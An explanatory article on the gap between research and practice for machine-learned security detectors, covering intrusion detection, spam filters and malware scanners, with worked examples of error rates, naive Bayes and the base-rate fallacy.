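# Why security teams distrust machine-learned detection tools: the gap between research and practice in intrusion detection, spam filtering and malware analysis

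## Three detection jobs and two professions

A learned detector is a program that judges whether something is malicious, using a procedure that a computer derived from example data. The older alternative is the rule, or signature, an explicit pattern that a person writes and that triggers an alert when something matches it. Researchers have proposed learned detectors for many security jobs since the late 1980s. Three of the best studied are intrusion detection (spotting attacks on a network or computer), spam filtering (keeping unwanted mail out of inboxes) and malware analysis (working out whether a program is harmful and what it does). The mathematics is much the same in all three, but the people who run these systems have trusted learned detectors far more in some jobs than in others.

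### A connection, a message and a file

An intrusion detection system (IDS) monitors a network or a single computer for abnormal or malicious activity and raises alerts. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes an IDS as either an appliance on the network or software on each machine. Such systems are common, and NIST (2007), the US standards agency, already considered them essential for nearly every organisation.

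Suppose an office computer requests a page from a web server outside the company. Suricata, an open-source IDS, reads the passing traffic, reassembles the packets into the original request and compares it with its rules. Suricata's manual page *Rules Format* explains one example rule. The rule begins with an action, "alert", followed by a header that restricts it to web traffic going from the home network to the outside. The remaining options require an open connection, a request that uses the GET method (the usual way of fetching a page) and an address containing the word "rule". If every condition holds, Suricata raises an alert with the text "HTTP GET Request Containing Rule in URI". The page still loads as usual, and somebody has to look at the alert and decide whether it matters. If the action were "drop" and Suricata were running as an intrusion prevention system, it would also discard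 the matching packet.

Most people who run Suricata use rulesets that others have written. Writing them is skilled manual work, and academics paid it little attention, although by 2026 they had been publishing on learned intrusion detection for almost forty years. *How It's Made* (2026) introduced Suricap, a platform for recording how people write network detection rules, and used it to produce what the paper describes as the first academic characterisation of the process.

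Gmail handles incoming messages differently. Its learned filters examine the sending machine's network address, the sender's domain, whether a bulk sender has authenticated itself, and what users have done with earlier mail, according to *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters* by Kumaran, the Google manager responsible for Gmail's security. If the filters classify a message as spam, it stays out of the inbox, and no employee has to approve the decision. The filters also learn from users who mark messages as spam or signal that a sender is welcome. Kumaran says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. That is the company's own figure, and Kumaran gives no accompanying figure for wanted mail that the filters stop by mistake.

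The provider also maintains the filter. Google (2026) reported that Gmail's spam checking failed at high rates for almost five hours on 24 January 2026. Automated monitoring alerted Google's engineers within ten minutes, and they added capacity and cut the load. Users saw a banner warning that Gmail had not scanned the message, but they did not have to repair anything.

When someone downloads a program file on a Windows machine running Microsoft Defender Antivirus, small machine-learned models on the device reach a verdict within milliseconds, and if the file is unknown, the software sends a description of it, or the file itself, to Microsoft's servers, according to the company. The servers then check it using heuristics (rules of thumb), machine learning and automated analysis, according to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*. The analysis can include "detonation", which means running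 the file in isolation to see what it does. Microsoft notes that the file can take a moment longer to open during these checks. If the verdict is malicious, the software blocks the file without asking anyone.

People get involved when the verdict is wrong. Under Microsoft's procedure, a company's security team classifies the alert, reviews what the software did to the file, defines an exclusion if necessary and submits the file for another analysis. The vendor then typically issues a signature update, which usually reaches customers automatically, according to text/plain's blog post *Security Software False Positives* (2026). One correction by the vendor can therefore fix the same mistake on many machines. An IDS alert about odd traffic inside one company usually can't be referred to a vendor in this way, so the company's own staff have to resolve it, often using knowledge that nobody outside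 the company has.

### Rules, classifiers and anomaly detection

A rule catches what its author described and anything else that fits the pattern. Rules are convenient because a person can read them, see why they matched and change them. But someone must have seen or imagined an attack before they can write a rule for it.

A classifier learns from examples of both classes, each labelled malicious or harmless. Developers first turn every item into a list of features, such as a message's words and its sender's history, or the system functions a file calls. Training then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its output agrees with the labels as often as possible. The trained classifier gives each new item a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Learning from labelled data in this way is called supervised learning. In *SoK*, Jiang, Nagra and Ahammad (2016) counted work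 from 2008 to early 2016, mostly from leading security conferences, and found that nearly two thirds of it used supervised learning.

Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks, because the system learns what is normal and flags whatever departs from it. The idea goes back to Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which proposed that security violations would show up as abnormal patterns in a computer's audit records, the log of who did what. Denning's model keeps a profile of how each subject (a user, say) behaves towards each object (a file or a program). In one of its simplest versions, the profile holds the mean and standard deviation of some quantity, such as session length, and a new value counts as abnormal if it lies more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of values fall that far out, whatever the shape of the distribution,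 so for *d* = 4 at most 6.25 percent do.

The model needs no prior knowledge of a system's weaknesses or of the type of intrusion, so in principle it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But the inequality bounds only how often ordinary behaviour will look strange. It does not show whether a strange value comes from an intruder or from an employee working late before a deadline. Telling them apart requires Denning's hypothesis to hold on the network in question, and statistics on normal behaviour cannot establish that it does.

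### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview*, a textbook chapter, defines four possible outcomes for a detector. A true positive is an attack that the detector flags, and a false positive is legitimate activity that it flags. A false negative is an attack that it misses, and a true negative is legitimate activity that it does not flag. These definitions also apply to messages and files.

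Take an invented mailbox of 1,000 messages, of which 400 are spam. The filter flags 380 of the spam messages and, by mistake, 3 of the 600 wanted ones. That makes 380 true positives, 20 false negatives, 3 false positives and 597 true negatives. The usual measures follow:

- Detection rate, the share of malicious items that the detector flags: 380 / 400 = 95 percent.
- False positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: 3 / 600 = 0.5 percent.
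- Precision, the share of flagged items that really are malicious: 380 / 383, or about 99.2 percent.
- Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right: 977 / 1,000 = 97.7 percent.
- Base rate, the share of items that are malicious before any detector looks at them: 400 / 1,000 = 40 percent.

The same spam filter can have different precision and accuracy in different mailboxes, because both depend on the base rate, the share of incoming mail that is spam. Setting a stricter threshold catches more spam but also blocks more wanted mail.

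These calculations require knowing the correct classification of each item, which the labels provide in a research dataset. On a live network, an analyst has to investigate whether an alert was a true positive. A false negative produces no alert to investigate, so a team may learn of it months later or never. Error rates also depend on where and when they are measured, so a rate from a university network in May might not hold at a bank in December. In a bulletin on testing intrusion detection systems, NIST (2003) defined the false alarm measurement as the rate of false positives in a given environment during a particular time frame.

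### The people on either side

Organisations that take attacks seriously have a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors their systems, detects and analyses attacks, responds to them and helps with recovery. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the US not-for-profit research organisation MITRE, describes this work, the core of which is handling incidents. An analyst first triages each alert, checking it quickly and either closing it as harmless or passing it on. Someone then investigates the remaining alerts, and the team contains any damage it finds. Many SOCs also collect intelligence about attackers, hunt for intruders that the alerts missed, track software vulnerabilities and build their own tools.

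There are thousands of these centres, and MITRE observes that no two are organised in exactly the same way. In a small firm, the job may be an extra duty for the person who looks after the computers. A large company may have several centres and another to coordinate them, and some organisations pay an outside provider to do the work. Qualified people are scarce, and many soon move on. Most organisations also generate more data than their centre can process. The guide therefore treats data collection as a trade-off, because collecting too little may miss the evidence of an attack, while collecting too much overwhelms both tools and analysts.

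MITRE also stresses that a team needs to know what its organisation does, which systems matter most and how its users normally behave. A file transfer that is a nightly backup at one company can be a theft at another. Practitioners, in this sense, are responsible for one particular live system, and they judge a tool by how it affects that system and their daily work.

Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, have to support a claim that one method works better than another. To make the comparison fair, they run the competing methods on the same benchmark dataset, a shared collection of labelled examples. They fit each method to one part of the data, test it on another part and report the rates. This became the custom early in intrusion detection. Jiang and colleagues' timeline includes an evaluation held by the US defence research agency DARPA in 1998 and the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining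 competition that set intrusion detection as its task. This is a reasonable way to do science because a shared dataset lets a laboratory with no network of its own contribute and lets others check the result.

The two groups do not always recognise each other's problems. At a 2011 workshop, the computer scientist Konrad Rieck showed a slide with two verdicts on learned security tools, "This doesn't work!" and "That's already solved!" His slides then depicted the security and machine-learning communities separately. Smith and colleagues have since hypothesised that the two communities describe programs in different terms.

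### The puzzle of 2010

A year before that workshop, Sommer and Paxson (2010), two researchers with long experience of monitoring real networks, wrote what became the standard account of the disagreement. In *Outside the Closed World*, they noted that academics had published extensively on finding intrusions with machine learning, especially anomaly detection, but hardly anyone used such systems in operation. Machine learning had meanwhile succeeded in product recommendation, in reading printed text and, within security, in spam filtering. They asked why intrusion detection still relied on rules if the methods were sound and the need was real.

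They answered that finding attacks differs fundamentally from the tasks at which learning does well, for several reasons. Learning methods are better at recognising things similar to their training examples than at picking out something new, but an anomaly detector is meant to find new attacks. Every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed intrusion can do serious damage. The detector reports that some activity is unusual, but the operator needs to know what happened and what to do, a mismatch known as the semantic gap. Network traffic varies so much, even within one organisation, that a stable picture of "normal" is hard to obtain. Sound evaluation is difficult because good public data are scarce and real traffic contains private information. Attackers also adapt to the detector.

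Spam filtering avoids many of these problems. Developers have plenty of examples of both spam and legitimate mail, and a missed spam message takes its reader only a few seconds to deal with, so they can tune the filter to avoid blocking wanted mail.

Sommer and Paxson considered machine learning a legitimate tool for intrusion detection and offered guidelines for using it well. These included choosing a narrow, clearly stated target and understanding why a detector produces the results it does. In 2020, the symposium where they had presented the paper gave it a Test of Time Award, according to the IEEE list of winners.

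Rieck (2011), in *Computer Security and Machine Learning*, extended the analysis from network intrusion detection to security in general and derived five requirements for learned tools. A tool must be effective, which for an IDS means finding attacks with a tolerable number of false alarms. It must be efficient, because speed is the main reason for automating the work. It must be transparent about how it reaches decisions, since "no practitioner is willing to operate a black-box system". It must be controllable, so that an operator can correct a false decision at once and adapt the system when the network changes. It must also be robust, because attackers target any new defence and may tamper with the training data or look for ways around the model.

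Rieck judged that most earlier research had dealt only with the first two requirements, and that many researchers had used security "solely as a playground for benchmarking learning methods". Rieck argued this as an expert and did not survey practitioners. Rieck also conceded that conventional tools often fail the same requirements, and that many also raise false alarms. The five requirements therefore cannot by themselves explain why security teams tolerate faults in rules but not in learned detectors. Transparency and control seem the likelier part of the explanation, because an operator can open a bad rule and edit it. One of Rieck's proposals was to translate statistical models into string patterns and rules that an operator could refine by hand.

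Rieck disagreed outright with Sommer and Paxson on one point. Rieck took them to recommend machine learning only for preprocessing data, and objected that it can deliver its chief promise, protection against novel threats, only if learned detectors are used on the front line. A learned tool that only prepares data for people can do little harm when it errs, but it also stops no threats by itself. A front-line tool has to meet all five requirements as soon as it goes live.

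Later research has not closed the gap. In November 2026, *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* reported an attempt to replicate representative earlier experiments on widely used public datasets under progressively more conservative test conditions. It found "a substantial gap" between the published benchmark results and the detectors' performance under more realistic assumptions.

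## Where learned detectors were adopted and where they were not

Calling a learned detector "deployed" can mean that a vendor has built it into a product, that a customer has switched it on, or that the customer trusts it to act before a person checks its verdict, for instance by blocking a message or cutting off a machine. Two people can therefore look at the same product and disagree about whether security teams have adopted machine learning. Spam filters and many malware scanners are deployed in all three senses. Learned network intrusion detection has reached commercial products, but security teams rarely let it act alone.

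### Spam filters leave the laboratory

In 1998, people could buy junk mail filters that let them write their own rules. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues objected that few users could write robust rules, and that the rules would need constant revision as junk mail changed. Their filter instead learned from messages a user had already sorted. It checked each message for individual words, about 35 hand-picked phrases such as "FREE!", and about 20 other clues, such as whether the sender's address ended in ".edu" and what time the message arrived. The researchers thought up most of the 20 clues in one short meeting. From all these words, phrases and clues, a program kept the 500 that best separated junk from wanted mail.

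Sahami and colleagues first trained the filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. Using words alone, it caught 94.3 percent of the junk, with a precision of 97.1 percent. Using all the features, it caught 98.3 percent and flagged no wanted mail. But these messages came from folders whose owners had already deleted much of the ordinary mail that people read once and throw away. For a second test, the researchers trained the filter on one user's 2,593 messages from the previous year and applied it to everything that arrived in the following week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages (80 percent) and wrongly flagged 3 of 177 wanted ones, for a precision of 92 percent. This weaker result came from the test that was closer to real use, but the two tests used different mail, so the drop does not measure the effect of tidy folders exactly.

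The three mistakes were mild. One was a junk message forwarded to the user as a curiosity, and the other two were news stories of little interest. Sahami and colleagues concluded that such a filter was practical for commercial email programs.

Four years later, the programmer Graham (2002) arrived at much the same method in *A Plan for Spam* without knowing of this work. Graham had first spent about six months writing rules. A rule that searched only for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of Graham's spam and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of the other mail. The last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, however, and stricter rules blocked more wanted messages. Graham then built a filter from word counts in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 wanted ones. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no wanted mail.

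Those results came from a filter trained and tested on one person's mail. Graham replied that he was proposing exactly that, a personal filter for every user. An email program would need two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, and each click would give the filter another labelled example. Graham also found clues in the counts that he had never thought of. The code "ff0000", which makes text bright red on a web page, indicated spam as reliably as any pornographic term.

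Spam filtering also had a gap between research and practice, but a fairly short one. Two Bayesian filters were presented in 1998 but did not come into general use right away. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham blamed their error rates. The more effective filter, by Pantel and Lin, caught 92 percent of spam but wrongly flagged 1.16 percent of wanted mail. At that rate, someone who receives 100 wanted messages a day would lose about one a day.

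### How a naive Bayes filter combines words

Both filters use a method called naive Bayes. It compares how often each word appears in spam with how often it appears in wanted mail, and multiplies the evidence from all the words. Graham's *Will Filters Kill Spam?* gives the example of "cash", which appears in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 wanted messages. Suppose a new message also contains "free" and "tonight", which have the invented counts below.

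| Word | Spam messages containing it (of 1,000) | Wanted messages containing it (of 500) | Spam probability from this word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| cash | 200 (20%) | 3 (0.6%) | 0.971 |
| free | 300 (30%) | 30 (6%) | 0.833 |
| tonight | 10 (1%) | 50 (10%) | 0.091 |

For "cash", the last column is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006) = 0.971. To combine the words, the filter applies Bayes' theorem:

P(spam | words) = P(spam) × S / [P(spam) × S + P(wanted) × W]

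Here S is the product of the words' frequencies in spam, and W is the product of their frequencies in wanted mail. In the example, S = 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0006 and W = 0.006 × 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.000036. Graham's formula treats spam and wanted mail as equally likely beforehand, so P(spam) and P(wanted) cancel out. The result is 0.0006 / 0.000636, or about 0.943.

The method is called "naive" because multiplying the frequencies assumes that words occur independently within each kind of mail, which they don't. If "free" and "cash" tend to appear together in spam, the filter counts some of the same evidence twice and becomes too confident. Sahami and colleagues accepted that their filter's probabilities were not very accurate, but they inspected them and found that a high threshold still worked.

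Graham treated anything above 0.9 as spam, so the example message would go to the spam folder, but Sahami and colleagues would deliver it because they required 0.999. Graham's working filter also doubled every count from wanted mail to protect against false positives, which would lower the result to about 0.68 and let the message through. The thresholds and the doubling are all ways to account for how much worse it is to lose a wanted message than to receive an unwanted one.

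The filter's verdict is also easy to explain. Without "cash", the probability falls from 0.943 to 0.333, so the verdict depended on that word. Graham's full filter did the same calculation with the fifteen most informative words in a message.

### Rules with learned scores

SpamAssassin, a free filter that many mail servers run, kept the hand-written rules but used a program to set the weight of each one. Every rule that matches a message adds or subtracts points, and by default a total of 5 or more marks the message as spam, as Egressif explains. Graham disliked this design because nobody, including the developer, could say what a score meant or how many points the word "sex" deserved.

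The developers use a perceptron, a very simple neural network, to choose scores that keep both kinds of error low, rather than setting them by intuition, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?*. Versions before 3.0.0 used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate scores and keeps the better ones. According to notes from Apache SpamAssassin (2004), the older program took several hours on a powerful machine, while the perceptron took about 15 seconds on an ordinary one, so developers could quickly find out whether a new rule was useful.

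SpamAssassin also has a naive Bayes filter, and its output enters the total as further rules. Each band of probability has its own rule and score, as Packt describes. A message with an 80 percent probability of being spam may even receive more points from the Bayes rule than one with a 99 percent probability, because the second message will usually match many other rules as well. The program can therefore lower the second message's Bayes score to protect wanted mail and still catch the spam.

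A SpamAssassin operator can see which rules matched a message and change a rule's score. Setting the score to zero stops the rule from running. SpamAssassin therefore gives operators much of the control that Rieck later demanded of learned security tools, even though a program fitted the scores to data.

### The large mail providers

Large providers also combine learning with rules. In *Spam does not bring us joy*, Kumaran (2019) announced that Gmail had added models built with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, to its "existing ML and rules-based protections". The new models blocked about 100 million more spam messages a day and were particularly useful against image-based messages, messages with hidden content, and new domains that mixed a little spam into legitimate traffic.

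Google has kept adding models since then. One of them, RETVec, compares what characters look like, so that spammers cannot disguise a word by swapping in similar symbols, according to TechSpot's *Gmail wants to win the war on junk mail*. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reported that a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware blocked 20 percent more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported messages each day. *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026) reported that Gmail was blocking 100 million phishing attempts a day by October 2026.

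Microsoft describes a similar mixture for its business email, where the verdict on a message draws on its content, the sender's reputation, machine learning, human judgement and the customer's own policies. Customers cannot turn spam filtering off completely in Microsoft 365, so they have little to decide about adopting it. Microsoft notes, however, that they can write rules that let incoming mail bypass most of the filtering.

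These figures also leave out wanted mail that the filters stopped by mistake. Graham noted in 2002 that such errors would become harder to notice as filters improved, because people stop checking a spam folder that rarely contains wanted mail. Users' acceptance of automatic spam filtering is therefore weak evidence about its false positive rate.

### Malware scanners

Antivirus companies adopted learned components early. In the mid-1990s, IBM's antivirus product included a small neural network to recognise boot-sector viruses, which run before the operating system starts.

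The volume and variety of malicious files give vendors a strong reason to use machine learning. According to Google, Gmail's malware scanner processes more than 300 billion attachments a week, and 63 percent of the malicious documents it blocks differ from day to day. A signature that matches one exact file is of little use once the attacker changes it. Vendors can instead open each attachment in an isolated sandbox, but this takes much more computing.

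Google added a learned document scanner to Gmail for attacks that fall between those that traditional antivirus engines and sandboxes handle. According to the slides for Google's *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, antivirus engines handle bulk malware, while sandboxes handle the most sophisticated attacks but use more resources. Gmail uses several scanners together and calls on a sandbox when needed.

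Microsoft Defender Antivirus also checks files in stages. It blocks those it classifies as malicious without waiting for an analyst, so it meets the third and most demanding meaning of "deployed". The customer's staff may still have to work out how a blocked file arrived and what else the attacker did.

Vendors' documents show that these products use learned models, but give less information about how much the models contribute. Google's claim to block more than 99.9 percent of threats covers its learned models and all its other protections together, so it does not show how many files only a learned model would have caught.

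### Network intrusion detection

*The Missing Link in Network Intrusion Detection* (Dietz, Mühlhauser and colleagues, 2024) reports that most intrusion detection systems in use still rely on signatures, and that few organisations have adopted the learned systems that researchers propose. Snort and Suricata, two widely used open-source systems, rely mainly on rules.

In *Machine Learning in Intrusion Detection* (2024), Husák, Manoj and Kumar examined which learned intrusion detectors a security team could install. Husák belongs to a university incident response team, and discussions with practitioners and machine-learning experts prompted the study. The study found that practice had changed little in the more than ten years since Sommer and Paxson's paper, although other researchers had published critical assessments in that time, including *The Role of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* by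 Apruzzese and colleagues.

A search of GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, found that most projects applying machine learning to intrusion detection were written in Python. Most of the Python projects contained only scripts for training and testing models on existing datasets. Some projects contained only a paper or documentation. The vast majority could not read live network traffic or even a raw recording of it. Research publications, by contrast, were so plentiful that more than 30 surveys of the field appeared in 2023 alone.

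Husák and colleagues singled out only one open-source project for praise, Slips, from the Czech Technical University in Prague. Slips can process live traffic, recorded packets and connection summaries. It combines several learned models with rules of thumb and lists of known threats, and raises an alert only when enough evidence has accumulated. This design is much closer to SpamAssassin than to the single classifier in a typical research paper, but Husák and colleagues still regarded Slips as a prototype.

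Companies do sell learned products for monitoring networks, and the study names Vectra, Darktrace and ExtraHop. These products mostly use learning to find anomalies or to improve a broader detection and response service. They do not replace a signature-based IDS. Husák and colleagues had difficulty finding out which methods the products use, and in their conference slides they summed up the products as "interesting, but unclear how they work, mixed reviews".

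The study also examined what a team would lose by giving up its rules. An alert from a signature identifies the kind of attack, which usually indicates how to respond. Many learned systems report only that traffic is malicious or abnormal, so someone has to investigate what it is. An operator can switch off one bad rule or adjust one threshold, whereas changing a learned model usually means retraining it. Established rule engines can also keep up with fast networks, but researchers who propose learned systems seldom report how much traffic theirs can process per second.

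Practitioners often set thresholds so that a detection method produces no false positives, even if it then misses many attacks, because this lets them block attackers automatically. When blocking is automatic, a false positive could cut off legitimate users or damage the network. Researchers usually train learned systems to catch as many attacks as possible, which makes them risky to use for automatic blocking.

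Husák and colleagues nevertheless concluded that learned systems detect attacks better than traditional ones, but this conclusion rests on laboratory results. They found that researchers mostly compare learned systems with one another on the same datasets and rarely test them on live networks. They knew of no proper comparison between learned and traditional systems, and called for one.

A search of GitHub cannot find systems that companies sell or have built for their own use, and Husák and colleagues presented their study as preparation for a fuller survey and formal interviews. The study is good evidence that academic research has produced few usable tools, but much weaker evidence about what large companies run privately.

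They compared existing learned systems to pets, which need individual care, and argued that security teams need something more like cattle, which an owner can manage in large numbers. One shortcut would be to have AI write signatures for the IDS that a team already runs. The team could inspect the signatures and keep its existing equipment. Rieck had proposed something similar in 2011.

### What security teams report

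The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, surveys security operations centres every year. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reported that 40 percent of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools that were not part of their centre's defined operations, and that some 42 percent of centres used such tools without customising them.

Satisfaction with AI and machine learning was low. Of the three such technologies in the survey, two ranked at the bottom. One of the three, generative language tools, scored 2 out of 4. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) and its extended versions, which monitor individual computers for signs of attack and help the team respond, scored highest and were the only technology above 3. Crowley attributed the poor results for AI partly to the way organisations introduced it, often with no clear owner, too little money and no plan for fitting it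 into daily work. Crowley also expected the scores to improve, since equipment-inventory tools had ranked last in 2017 and had since risen to the middle.

A year later, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79 percent of 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools. Only 36 percent had made them part of a defined workflow, leaving 43 percent who used them informally. Thirty-eight percent used a vendor's product without customising it, 31 percent customised existing tools, and 20 percent built their own. EDR again received the highest satisfaction rating, and alerts from software on individual computers were the most common trigger for a response, at 86 percent.

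These surveys are useful but imprecise. An analyst who asks a chatbot to explain a log entry and a team that runs a learned detector on its network both count as users of AI. Only about 150 of the 444 respondents in 2026 answered the more detailed questions about satisfaction. People who respond may also differ from those who do not, so small changes between 2025 and 2026 mean little.

The results for EDR are hard to interpret because some endpoint products contain learned components. Respondents who rated "AI/ML" poorly may still have been praising machine learning when they praised EDR. The surveys did not ask which part of an EDR product people valued, and it might have been the rules, the records of what happened on a machine or the ability to disconnect that machine from the network.

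The available figures on whether teams let AI act on its own come from a vendor, Darktrace. In *Chapter 3* of its survey of security professionals, 74 percent said they were limiting how far AI could act on its own in their operations centre until its explanations improved. Some 92 percent said they needed to understand how a defensive tool makes decisions before they could trust it. Yet 89 percent said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs. Either that visibility is less useful than respondents suggested, or they are limiting AI for another reason, such as the damage a mistaken block could do.

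False positives remain a likely reason that some security teams have not adopted learned detectors. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that they were still the leading operational burden for detection teams. That finding covers detection tools in general, so part of the burden comes from rule-based tools.

### Has the gap closed?

There is a good case that the gap between research and practice has not closed. Signatures still dominate network intrusion detection, academic prototypes rarely run on live traffic, and security teams gave AI tools some of their lowest ratings in 2025. The problem that Sommer and Paxson described in 2010 is still easy to recognise in Husák's 2024 study.

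Someone who looks at vendors instead of research prototypes could argue that the gap closed long ago. Google and Microsoft rely on learned models to filter mail and scan files for enormous numbers of people. Both companies still use rules alongside these models, so using rules does not show that learning has failed. On this view, the remaining problems are with academic prototypes and with customers who have to make an unfamiliar tool work in their own organisation.

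The second account is convincing for spam and mostly convincing for malware. It is less convincing for network intrusion detection, where vendors sell products that use machine learning but outsiders have little evidence of how they work or how well. Most of these products look for anomalies, which a person must still investigate.

Adoption also depends on who maintains the detector. A large mail provider can collect labels from millions of users and employ specialists to retrain its models, but a security operations centre running a learned IDS on its own network has neither advantage. In the 2025 SANS survey, the most common answer to how many people a centre needs was ten, and those people also have to investigate the alerts.

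## Why small error rates produce mostly false alarms

A security team can investigate a limited number of alerts in a day. How much time it wastes on false alarms depends partly on the detector's error rates, but often more on the base rate, the share of events that are malicious. If attacks are rare enough, almost all of a detector's alerts will be false even if it wrongly flags only one harmless event in a thousand.

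*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces the problem with a medical test. The test is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because the 1 percent of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. People usually guess a much higher figure because they forget how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

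### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson then imagined a small computer site with a couple of dozen users. Its machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day, and it suffers two attempted intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records. One security officer, who probably has other duties, deals with the alarms. The calculation uses these symbols:

- I means that a record belongs to an intrusion, and ¬I that it does not.
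- A means that the detector raises an alarm.
- P(I) is the base rate, here 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002. P(¬I) is the remaining 0.99998.
- P(A | I) is the detection rate, the probability of an alarm if the record belongs to an intrusion.
- P(A | ¬I) is the false positive rate, the probability of an alarm if it does not.
- P(I | A) is the precision, the probability that an alarm is real.

An alarm can come about in two ways. The detector may flag an intrusive record, which happens with probability P(I) × P(A | I), or a harmless one, which happens with probability P(¬I) × P(A | ¬I). Precision is the first probability as a share of the total:

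P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(¬I) × P(A | ¬I)]

This formula multiplies the detection rate by 0.00002 and the false positive rate by 0.99998, which is about 50,000 times larger. The false positive rate therefore almost entirely determines the result. If the detector catches every intrusion, about two thirds of its alarms are real when it raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, but only about 2 percent are real when it raises one per 1,000. Lowering the detection rate from 100 to 70 percent reduces precision only from about 67 to 58 percent at the lower false positive rate.

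Axelsson compared this requirement with the few test results then available. Several detectors, including the statistical anomaly detectors, had false positive rates at least ten times too high. The best signature-based system in DARPA's evaluation came close to meeting the requirement, and so did two learned detectors that monitored the system calls of a few Unix programs. A learned detector with a narrow task might therefore meet it. But the DARPA evaluation used simulated traffic, and Axelsson doubted that its results would hold on real networks.

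Axelsson's inputs were also guesses, including the number of intrusions per day, and the model treats all intrusions as equally easy to detect. But Axelsson did not expect better data to make the detectors look more useful, because faster computers would produce more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

### One detector in three settings

The same formula shows why a detector can work well on email and badly on a network. This example applies a detector with a 99 percent detection rate and a 0.1 percent false positive rate to three invented datasets. The counts are averages, so they include fractions.

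| Setting | Malicious items | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 network events | 20 | 19.8 | 1,000 | about 2% |
| 10,000 files | 100 | 99 | 9.9 | about 91% |
| 1,000 email messages | 450 | 445.5 | 0.55 | about 99.9% |

An alert from this detector multiplies the odds that an item is malicious by 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. The odds rise from about 1:50,000 to only about 1:50 for a network event, from 1:99 to 10:1 for a file, and from 9:11 to 810:1 for a message. The alert is equally strong evidence in each case, but a network event is much less likely to be malicious to begin with.

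Even if the detector caught every attack on the network, its precision would stay at about 2 percent. For half the alerts to be real, it could raise only about 20 false alerts per million events, a false positive rate of about 2 in 100,000, which is fifty times lower than in the example. For nine alerts in ten to be real, the rate would have to be about 2 in a million. But a researcher who tested the original detector on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events would report a precision of 99.9 percent.

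A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates examined only the 1,020 or so network alerts, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would pass on about 20 real alerts and 1 false one, raising precision to 95 percent. In practice the mistakes are rarely independent, because if one detector flags a nightly backup as theft, the other may too.

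Roelofs (2024) evaluated a design of this kind at a company with more than 50,000 employees. A learned model combined weak signals from the company's existing alerts and found all 592 attacks, with only 2 false alarms. This suggests that a learned detector may be more useful for analysing existing alerts than for raising the first ones. However, such a model cannot find an attack that left no trace in the alerts it receives.

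### What each mistake costs

Precision does not measure how much harm an error does, and that harm varies widely, as Sommer and Paxson's comparison of intrusion detection with spam filtering showed. A false positive in a spam filter may hide a job offer or an invoice, and the recipient may never learn that it arrived. If a malware scanner quarantines a file that the operating system needs, the computer may stop working, and one faulty update can repeat the mistake on many machines. When a filter misses an ordinary advertisement, the recipient loses a few seconds, but a company that misses an intruder may lose its customer records.

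The right threshold for a detector depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that an item is malicious, F the loss from acting on a harmless item and M the loss from letting a malicious one through. Acting is worthwhile when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p exceeds F / (F + M). The 0.999 threshold that Sahami and colleagues chose for their junk mail filter implies that losing a wanted message is 999 times as bad as receiving an unwanted one.

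Such a threshold is practical for spam filters. Suppose a stricter setting reduces the false positive rate in the example from 0.1 to 0.01 percent but also lowers the detection rate from 99 to 95 percent. The user then has to delete about 18 more pieces of spam per 1,000 messages, but the filter loses one wanted message in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. Many people would accept that tradeoff.

The same change helps the network much less. False alerts fall from 1,000 to 100, but five in six alerts are still false. The detector also now misses one of the 20 malicious events, up from almost none, and that event might be the only trace of a serious break-in.

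A security team may also have too few people to investigate every alert that is worth investigating. If a missed intrusion costs 1,000 times as much as an investigation, then under the rule any alert with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being real should be investigated. In the network example, 2 percent of alerts are real, so all of them qualify. But at ten minutes each, 1,020 alerts would take 170 hours, or a full working day for about 21 people. A team of ten would have to ignore some alerts or raise the threshold, even though the rule justifies investigating all of them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

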